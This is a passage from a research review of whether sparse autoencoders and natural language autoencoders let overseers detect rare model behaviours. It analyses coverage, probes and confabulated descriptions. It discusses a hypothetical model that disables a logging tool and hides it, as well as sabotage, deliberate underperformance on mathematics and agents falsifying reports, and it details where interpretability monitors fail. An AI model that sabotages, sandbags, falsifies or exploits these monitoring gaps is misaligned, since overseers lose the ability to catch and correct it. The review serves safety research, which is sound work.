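To see why, suppose two features are at right angles, each has strength 1, and only one entry can be active. When both features are present, the squared length of the activation is 2. A pure entry, pointing along the first feature, recovers 1 of that, while a blended entry, halfway between the two, recovers all 2. When only the first feature is present, the pure entry recovers 1 and the blend 0.5. Over all the activations that contain the first feature, the blend recovers more on average if the second feature is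 present in more than a third of them. A rare feature that nearly always occurs alongside a common one is well above that threshold, so if it gets an entry at all, the entry will probably be a mixture.

For a real model, nobody knows the right number of active entries. Developers choose it partly by reconstruction error, which is lower for the worse dictionary in both of these examples.

### How realistic the data are

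Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features are independent, and argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. That may be true of correlations, but the small number of dimensions works the other way. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.36. Reading off one feature also picks up noise from the others that are active, with a typical size of

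√(number of active features / number of dimensions)

relative to the strength of a feature. In this experiment that is √(20/100), or 0.45. A model with 5,000 dimensions and 100 active features would have noise of only 0.14. Part of the dismal 7 to 9 per cent may therefore come from crowding that a large model does not have.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. The nearest-neighbour similarity between features is about 0.15, which matches their estimate for a billion features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Features are correlated, and two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies, where, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 entries, a quarter of the feature count, because they think SAEs for real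 models always have too few entries.

SAEs do better on this data, but not perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each entry as a detector for its best-matching feature and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Probes they trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain information that single entries do not capture. Matching Pursuit, the design with the best reconstruction, recovered features poorly. When the features overlapped more, its explained variance rose but its recovery fell.

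Korznikov and colleagues repeated their comparison on this data. TopK again came first, with an average similarity between true features and their nearest entries of 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active entries. The other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50, although they explained 77 to 89 per cent of the variance. Crowding features into 100 dimensions therefore does not fully explain the gap between reconstruction and recovery.

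SynthSAEBench is less useful for studying rarity itself, because its rarest features appear in roughly 1 activation in 2,000, and the rare behaviours that matter for oversight may be hundreds of times rarer. Both data sets also assume that every feature is a single random direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this as a best case, since an SAE that fails on data that fits its assumptions is very unlikely to work on a real model.

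### What a low similarity score means

Cosine similarity compares a feature with one entry at a time. A feature that matches no single entry may still be present in the summary as a combination of several, and a probe could recover it from that combination.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows how large this difference can be. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, then trained probes to detect whether a given feature was active from only a few entries. For almost every SAE, probes using 16 entries were more than 99 per cent accurate on features among the 4,096 most frequent. Yet the average similarity between entries and their matched features was only 0.56 to 0.79. Many of those features would have counted as poorly recovered if judged by direction alone.

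That result concerns fairly common features and test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If a feature were present in 1 of every 2,000 activations, a probe with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every real case. Such a probe also needs labelled examples.

Korznikov and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that researchers label SAE entries and switch them on or off one at a time, which makes sense only if single entries correspond to features. This answer seems right for an overseer who reads a list of labels, but the 7 to 9 per cent figure overstates the loss for one who trains probes on the whole summary.

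The score can also be too high. Bal tested whether the matched entries responded to their features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matches never activated when the feature was present, and in a degraded one 17 of 22 never did, including some with a similarity of almost exactly 1. Some of these failures come from features that the network stores in opposite directions. Bal ignored the sign of the similarity, so an entry pointing exactly the wrong way counted as a perfect match. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this mistake by keeping the sign. But only a few entries can be active at once, so an entry pointing the right way can still stay inactive when its feature is present, and a monitor that relies on its activation will then miss the feature.

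### Partly random SAEs on real models

The failures on synthetic data would matter less if the usual tests on real models could detect them. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three versions that had random parts. The first fixed the dictionary directions at random values. The second let the directions move but kept each at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The third fixed the encoder weights at random values, so it learned only the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions.

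The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries. Probing accuracy is how often a probe using only one or five entries correctly detects a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing gives 0.5. The editing score is higher when a change to the entries alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

| Score | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
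|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five entries | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label 200 entries from each SAE and use the labels to predict when the entries would activate. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the trained SAE and 88 per cent for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values.

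They conclude that good scores do not certify that an SAE has found real features. That is fair, but it is generous to say that the random versions "match" the trained SAE, because the comparison takes the best random version for each score separately, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all of the scores. Over two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better at single-entry probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30.

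The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In both versions with random or nearly random directions, the encoder could still learn when each entry should activate, and probing depends only on when entries activate. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained SAE among its entries, probing accuracy stayed at 0.86. An SAE with random weights throughout scored 0.74 on the same test, and its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. So the usual scores separate trained SAEs from wholly random ones, although 0.74 could mislead someone who expects a random SAE to score 0.5.

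Partly random versions of TopK were competitive too, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple set-up. This inference is weak because, by their own argument, these scores can't establish whether an SAE has recovered the true features, and because TopK also came first on SynthSAEBench.

The tests use common concepts, such as professions, product categories and news topics, which is a more basic problem for rare behaviours because an SAE could do well on all of them with no entry for anything unusual. Korznikov and colleagues did examine rare entries in SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They compared images that activated trained and random entries, using only entries active less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Some trained entries were clearer at two of the four layers, but many at the other two remained ambiguous.

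### How much data reproducible features need

Researchers can check whether two SAEs find the same features even without a list of the true ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same entry in the reference, each with a similarity above 0.7.

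For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction rose from 2.2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 16.9 per cent at 25 million and 28.9 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so a developer who stopped training when it levelled off would have a dictionary whose entries were still changing.

These totals don't separate rare features from common ones, but rare features plausibly need the most data. A feature that is active on one token in a million appears about 5 times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million. Some of the improvement may come from longer training instead. Ghosh and colleagues say the number of training steps was fixed, but also that each run used every selected activation only once, which is hard to reconcile with a constant batch size. The shared fractions may also be too high. Two of the three matched pairs they print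 occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. SAEs that started from different weights would probably agree less.

### Absorption of rare letters

In one measurement on a real model, rare features did not fare worse than common ones. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined absorption in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, using features for the first letter of a word. When absorption occurs, an entry for "starts with S" may fail to activate on "short", for instance. Absorption rates were below 10 per cent for the rare letters Q, J and X, and across all 26 letters absorption if anything rose with frequency. The rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.04), but the ordinary correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

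The direction of the trend makes sense because absorption requires a specialised entry, and a common letter begins more words that are frequent enough to have one. A rare feature with few common special cases may therefore be fairly safe from absorption.

But first letters are a mild test of rarity, since even words beginning with Q appear every several hundred words or so. The measure also works only when the dictionary has a general entry for the feature, from which cases can go missing. Most of the long tail in the 3,200-feature experiment had no entry at all, so there was nothing for a specialised entry to absorb.

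## Measurements on real language models with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have only partial lists of what a real model represents, so they use these to test what an SAE misses. Some measure coverage by taking concepts that the model demonstrably knows and looking for a dictionary entry for each one. Others collect labelled examples of one property and compare a detector that uses the model's activations with one that uses the SAE. The coverage results largely match the theory's prediction that rarer concepts are less likely to have an entry. In the detection tests, SAEs do worse than simple probes even on common properties, but researchers have hardly tested them on rare ones.

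### Which concepts get an entry

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. To find the entry for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five entries most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each entry from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether the explanation specifically matched the concept, so an entry for mid-twentieth-century physicists would not have counted as one for Feynman.

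Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest dictionary, with 34 million entries, included only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues investigated what determines whether a concept gets an entry. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had an entry, while those that seldom appeared did not. Larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

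In each dictionary, the cut-off frequency, at which a concept had an even chance of having an entry, was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. Live entries are those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Share never active in the sample | Live entries | Frequency at which a concept has an even chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
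| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries. We can apply the same rule to the model that disables a logging tool in one conversation in a million. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the sabotage takes up ten of them, the behaviour occurs on 1 token in 100 million. A dictionary would need about 100 million live entries to have an even chance of including one for this behaviour, which is eight times as many live entries as the largest dictionary had. If only 35 per cent of entries were live, as in that dictionary, it would need nearly 300 million entries in total. The training data would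 probably have to grow in proportion.

This extrapolation is rough, partly because the rule comes from names. A name is a single word that a researcher can search for and count, and it nearly always means the same thing, although the count for the element lead included other uses of the word. Nobody knows how to count the occurrences of "decides to hide a failure" in a training set, and a model may represent such a decision using features much more common than the decision itself.

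Templeton and colleagues note that an SAE without an entry for New York City could still identify it by activating one entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. A missing entry therefore lowers coverage but doesn't show that the summary has lost the information. A probe on the SAE's entries could have shown whether the SAE had kept the information about the missing boroughs, but they don't report one.

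It is also unclear how much the SAE is responsible for the missing features. Its training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so names that were rare in its data were also rare in Sonnet's. Sonnet may never have developed a single direction for some of the less famous boroughs, even though it could answer questions about them. In that case, no dictionary, however large, would find one.

The definition of a live entry can also exclude entries for rare behaviours. An entry that activates on 1 token in 100 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so it would usually count as dead. Most of the 22 million dead entries are probably useless, and Templeton and colleagues hope that better training will reduce their number. But a developer who deletes dead entries to save memory would also delete any that served a very rare feature.

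Coverage was much better for broad safety concepts. The same dictionaries had entries for deception, power-seeking, flattery of the user, and security flaws in code. Some of these activated both on examples of a concept and on abstract discussion of it. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these entries, because knowing about lies is different from lying. An overseer could therefore expect an entry for deception to exist, but would still have to check whether it activates when the model itself is deceiving.

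### A rare colour in photographs of birds

People can label every photograph in a dataset for hundreds of attributes, so researchers can look for rare attributes that have no convenient name to search for. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape. They trained SAEs on the vectors that two image models produce for whole photographs. For each attribute, they searched for up to three SAE entries that together were active on the photographs with that attribute.

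The search failed for purple underparts, which are very rare in the collection. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen entries showed a bird with them. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. That is plausible, but the dictionary had only 256 entries, fewer than the number of attributes, so it could not have given each attribute its own entry. They don't report whether a larger dictionary found the colour. The search also failed for orange upperparts, which are more common, because the entries responded to the colour orange regardless of where on the bird it was.

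Larger dictionaries did not reliably help in these experiments. With TopK, the match between entries and attributes improved as dictionaries grew, up to 2,048 entries. But when Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change a single attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, the matched entries responded much less reliably in the larger TopK dictionaries. Some of the apparent improvement was due to chance, since the matching score of an untrained SAE also rose with the number of entries. Korznikov and colleagues suspect the same effect in language models, where some of the tens of thousands of entries will correlate with any given concept by chance.

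In every dictionary, the entries matched the attributes much less well than probes on the original vectors did, so the image models had represented more of the attributes than the entries expressed. Something similar happens in language models, even with concepts that aren't rare. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on sentences in which every combination of word and grammatical role was known, such as "actor" as the subject. Ordinary SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but their entries matched these concepts less closely than the entries of SAEs guided by labels. An SAE could therefore reconstruct activations well and also have well-matched entries, but the ordinary training objective didn't reward the matching.

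### What the residual contains

Coverage studies need a list of concepts to look for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by studying the residual itself. They ran 300 passages of ordinary text through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, which gave them about 247,000 activations, and computed what released SAEs had failed to reconstruct in each one. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the original activation:

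residual = linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the part of the SAE's error that the linear map can predict from the activation. If an SAE has no entry for some feature, the feature's contribution ends up in the residual, and the map can predict much of it. Mistakes the SAE introduces, for example by activating the wrong entries, should be harder to predict linearly.

Between 15 and 72 per cent of the residual was linearly predictable, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but barely changed the nonlinear error, provided the number of active entries stayed about the same. They infer that the features a larger dictionary would learn, which they call absent features, are all in the linear part. But when they extrapolated the trend, the total error levelled off before the linear error had disappeared.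 On this account the residual consists of absent features, linear error that would remain at any dictionary size, and nonlinear error.

The split seems to reflect a real difference. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the residual, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and had entries that were harder to interpret. Replacing the activations with the original SAE's reconstructions made the language model worse at predicting text, and both parts of the residual contributed to the damage roughly in proportion to their size.

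Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on a token by a constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token. An overseer who switches to a larger SAE should therefore expect the average error to fall, but mostly the same tokens to have the largest errors. Anyone who has the activations and their reconstructions can easily find these tokens by computing the error.

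This experiment can't establish that the absent features are the rare ones. A feature active on 1 token in 100,000 would appear only two or three times in the whole sample. All three components are also shares of variance, and such a feature contributes only a few millionths of the variance. The absent features that Engels and colleagues measured must mostly be common enough to affect an average, and the features that matter most for oversight could all be missing without changing any of their numbers.

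### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs would help with a practical safety task, recognising that a user wants help with something harmful. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. To make the task harder, they wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They also turned some alarming text into innocent tasks, such as counting its words.

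They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. They expected SAEs to do well on this second set because a detector limited to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. No single SAE entry matched the probe, even on the training data. Detectors that combined about 20 entries were almost perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the unfamiliar set.

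The SAEs' training data explained part of the gap. Google had trained them on general text laid out as user prompts, without replies from the chat model. When Smith and colleagues trained them further on real chat data, the gap to the linear probe narrowed by about half. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that comparisons of SAE designs can be misleading when their training data differs, since a design may seem better only because its training data covered the concept.

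The other half of the gap is harder to explain by rarity. Smith and colleagues found that adding the harmful requests themselves to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some of the entries so they could learn something new. Both comparisons were noisy, but they suggest that an SAE can be trained on many examples of a property and still not give it a clean entry. One possible reason is that "harmful intent" is a loose category that people impose on many features, rather than a single feature.

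Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which is close to the test for lost information described in the first section. On familiar data, the AUROC was less than 0.003 lower than with probes on the activations. On unfamiliar data, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with one trained further on chat. Since the probe on the activations scored 0.999, a fall of 0.048 means the probe on the reconstructions misranked about 5 per cent of harmful-harmless pairs, instead of about 0.1 per cent.

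They conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information. This is likely but not certain, because the information may still be there and the probe on the reconstructions may have learned a direction that worked only for the training examples. Training another probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar examples would settle the matter, since that probe would fail only if the information had been lost.

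The SAEs did prove useful for inspecting the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the entries that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before running the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the inspection with the SAE.

These results led the team to put less effort into basic SAE research. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about rare behaviours. A harmful request is a property of the user's text, while the worry about summaries concerns something the model itself computes. Harmful examples were also plentiful in the data. The experiment shows that an SAE can lose part of a common, easily detected property, which is discouraging for rarer ones, but it doesn't measure how the loss changes with frequency.

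One of the team's side recommendations, to weight each entry's label score by how often the entry activates, could make matters worse for rare features. Researchers often score how well a label predicts an entry's activity and then average the scores equally over all entries. Smith and colleagues point out that a useless SAE could do well on this measure if it had many readable entries that almost never activated and a few unreadable ones that did all the reconstruction. Weighting by activation is sensible for judging how readable the summary of a typical token is. But an entry that activates on 1 token in a million would then count for a ten-thousandth as much as one that activates on 1 in 100, so a developer who relied on the weighted score would have little reason to care whether the rare entry's label was right.

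### Few examples and unbalanced classes

SAEs might do better on properties other than harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, from whether a headline appeared on a front page to whether one sentence follows from another. They looked especially at difficult conditions. Two of these, having very few labelled examples and having very few positive ones, resemble the position of someone studying a rare behaviour.

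For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods on a validation set and recorded how well it did on test data. Then they repeated the process with detectors based on SAE entries added to the options. This is a fairer test than asking whether an SAE ever beats the standard methods, because with 113 tasks and many SAEs, some will do so by chance.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. The SAEs gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. So if an overseer has caught a handful of real cases of a behaviour, SAE entries are not a better basis for training a detector than the activations.

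But 5 per cent is far higher than the frequency of the behaviours that worry overseers. Also, only the detector's labels were scarce in this experiment. The concepts themselves, such as sports and emotions, were common in the SAEs' training text. For a rare behaviour, both the detector and the SAE would have few examples, and the SAE's performance would probably fall more than it did here.

Individual entries in this study failed in ways that would matter to a monitor. One entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on the same scale as AUROC. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. Another entry detected Italian subjects with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an overseer searching the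 labels for Italy would have missed it.

An SAE did have a clear advantage in one case. About 25 per cent of the labels in a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong, according to a vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE entry for ungrammatical text did much better than logistic regression trained on the bad labels. SAEs learn their entries without labels, so bad labels cannot corrupt them. This could help with behaviours that human reviewers often misjudge, if the dictionary contains a suitable entry.

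An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE detectors that take each entry's highest value across all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their data sets. The SAE detectors outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of these data sets when the ordinary probes used only the last token, but on 8.7 per cent when those probes could also use every token.

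Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, got more mixed results with a concept closer to a model's own reasoning, namely whether the model has the information to answer a question. They searched dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the entries that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages of text. The best entries were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a linear probe.

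Neither method was reliable when the same detectors were tried on other kinds of question, including equations with undefined variables and questions about the ages of celebrities, some of them invented. A few entries matched the probe on a second set of reading questions, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The chosen entries performed poorly on yes-or-no questions.

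The dictionaries contained good entries for several of these other tasks, but the search on the first data set had not found them. Heindrich and colleagues found that combining more of the top entries improved results on the original questions but not on the new ones. A suitable entry may therefore exist and still be of no use to an overseer, because finding it takes examples from the situation where the behaviour will occur, and those examples are missing when the behaviour is rare.

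All three detection studies mainly used Gemma 2 models and Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, and the first two share some authors. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between SAE entries and probes also appears on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, where the labels are correct by construction, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma Scope.

### Whether SAEs are for discovery instead

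Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that the tests used SAEs for the wrong task, since in every case a researcher named the concept beforehand. In one of their examples of using SAEs to discover concepts instead, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, picked out the entries that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct questions to a language model.

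In their second example, a language model was asked for a rhyming couplet and wrote a first line ending in "it". Before the model began the second line, one entry for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word it eventually used, were already active. Researchers had not known in advance that the model would plan its rhyme, and they confirmed that it had by intervening on the model.

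This answers the detection studies well, because an overseer with labelled examples can train a probe. It answers the worry about rare behaviours much less well, because discovery depends on coverage even more than detection does. In the headline example, a concept could contribute only if the dictionary had an entry for it and that entry was active on enough headlines to correlate with clicks. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would probably meet neither condition.

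The rhyming example is more encouraging because it needed only one conversation. If an overseer already had the transcript in which the model disabled the logging tool, the SAE entries active at that moment might well help explain why. But the overseer would first need some other way to find that transcript. The dictionary would also need entries for the concepts involved, which is more likely for concepts that are common in ordinary text, such as rabbits and rhymes.

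Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable entries do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check each hypothesis against the data before believing it. Such checks remove false leads, but they don't catch concepts that have no entry and so never produce a hypothesis. Overseers of rare behaviours have the most reason to fear these omissions.

In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks raised a different objection. Even a perfect SAE, with an entry for every concept, might not produce detectors that generalise better than linear probes, so in Marks's view the experiment did not really test how complete or accurate SAEs are. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts. Both points seem fair, since a perfect SAE would not necessarily outperform linear probes but should preserve all the information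 in the activation when reconstructing it.

Marks also estimated that discovery accounts for only about 35 per cent of the value of interpretability. Marks thought that behaviours people can describe but cannot isolate with data were more important. For example, a model may tell users what it believes or what they believe, and no label can distinguish these behaviours when the beliefs agree. Many rare behaviours seem to fall into this group. Sabotage is easy to describe, but nobody has a thousand genuine examples of it from the model they want to monitor. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would often be a problem in practice if developers put as much effort into creating suitable data as they now put into interpretability.

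### Newer models and newer dictionaries

Work on SAEs continued after the negative results, but newer designs have not changed those results much. By the end of 2025 Google had released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat the alternatives on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks.

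Probes have continued to do well on newer and larger models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for deception on models including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. It trained them only on false statements about material in the context, then tested them on cases where a model misrepresented something about itself. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This supports the idea that developers can create training examples for a behaviour they have rarely or never observed. It also shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but not that an SAE would keep it.

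The probes failed on only one of the study's model organisms, a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics, where they scored 0.63. Deliberate underperformance is one of the behaviours an overseer most needs to detect, because it could make every other test of the model's abilities misleading.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many real cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations to detect when an agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979. With the alarm threshold set so that 2 per cent of innocent turns triggered it, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the transcripts with falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent, and would produce about 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 innocent turns. DeepMind's figure of 0.999 is much better, but because it is also an average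 over pairs of examples, it doesn't show how many harmful requests the probe would catch if an overseer could tolerate only one false alarm in 100,000.

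## Tests of summaries written in plain language

A natural language autoencoder has no fixed dictionary, so it could in principle describe the logging-tool conversation as "the model disabled the tool and is hiding this". Whether it would do so depends on what its training rewards, and several groups tested this in 2026.

### How the training works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they want to study. The first stays frozen and supplies activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second becomes the verbalizer, which generates a description of each activation. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the verbalizer's fixed prompt. The third becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map converts its activation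 on the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Plain copies of the model can't do either job, and the verbalizer at first produces nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item must describe the very end of the text. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

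In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely, while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to recover the original activation more closely from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The NLAs in the paper finished with an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

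This procedure does not reward descriptions for mentioning what an overseer cares about. The warm start favours information that helps predict the next words, and the main stage rewards descriptions that bring the reconstructed vector closer to the original. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as explained variance rose.

### Checking for a private code

Two models trained together might develop a code that only they can read. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered explained variance much more, but condensing also removes content.

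Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When another model rewrote a description without changing its meaning, the reconstruction typically moved 2.1 per cent of the way towards the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. Shuffling the description's words moved it 15.2 per cent of the way. About one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25 per cent of the way, and Denamganaï could not tell from the text which ones would.

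So the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary English meaning of the descriptions. An overseer probably doesn't need to worry that the real message is encoded some other way, but the descriptions can still be false.

### False claims that help reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a second model check the claims in each description against that text. About 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims that named something and 24 per cent of claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. False claims remained about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

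The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so an overseer can't use reconstruction error to pick out the false claims in a single description.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this ordering reflects closeness rather than truth. The wrong chronicle still points towards Korean history, so naming it moves the vector in roughly the right direction. They add that if training discouraged false claims, fewer would remain at the end.

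An experiment in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* supports this reading. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in 400 descriptions with others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. Yet 90 per cent of those specifics were already false before they were replaced. The reconstructor apparently relies on wrong details because they resemble the right ones. This is compatible with the deletion results, since the reconstructor can use the rest of the description to make up for a missing detail, but a replaced detail leads it to a different reconstruction.

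According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers read the descriptions for themes instead of single claims and try to confirm what they find by other methods. They also trust a claim more if it recurs on several tokens, because recurring claims proved more likely to be true. This is sensible for typical text but makes behaviour that is rare within an input easier to miss. In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that contradicted a tool's output, and the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where it gave that answer. A reader who trusted only recurring claims would have discounted the mention of deception.

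### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï discusses an experiment that changed only the warm start. Researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B normally and another on descriptions they had told Claude to make false. A language model then judged whether the claims in each NLA's descriptions fitted the text.

| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end | Explained variance at the end |
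|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False descriptions | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. The main stage of training also made the normal NLA less truthful.

In the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for them to score well. Descriptions from the released open NLAs usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. In *Some observations about NLA explanations*, deleting the first two paragraphs harmed reconstruction only a little, while deleting the last harmed it much more. An NLA can therefore score well by being right about the final token. A remark about the model's goals would more naturally go in the earlier paragraphs, which affect the score least.

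The 7.6 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to NLAs for larger models. The experiment used one small model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat for their NLAs. But the comparison shows that a description can be almost entirely wrong even when the explained variance is about 0.7.

### Telling a true account from a false one

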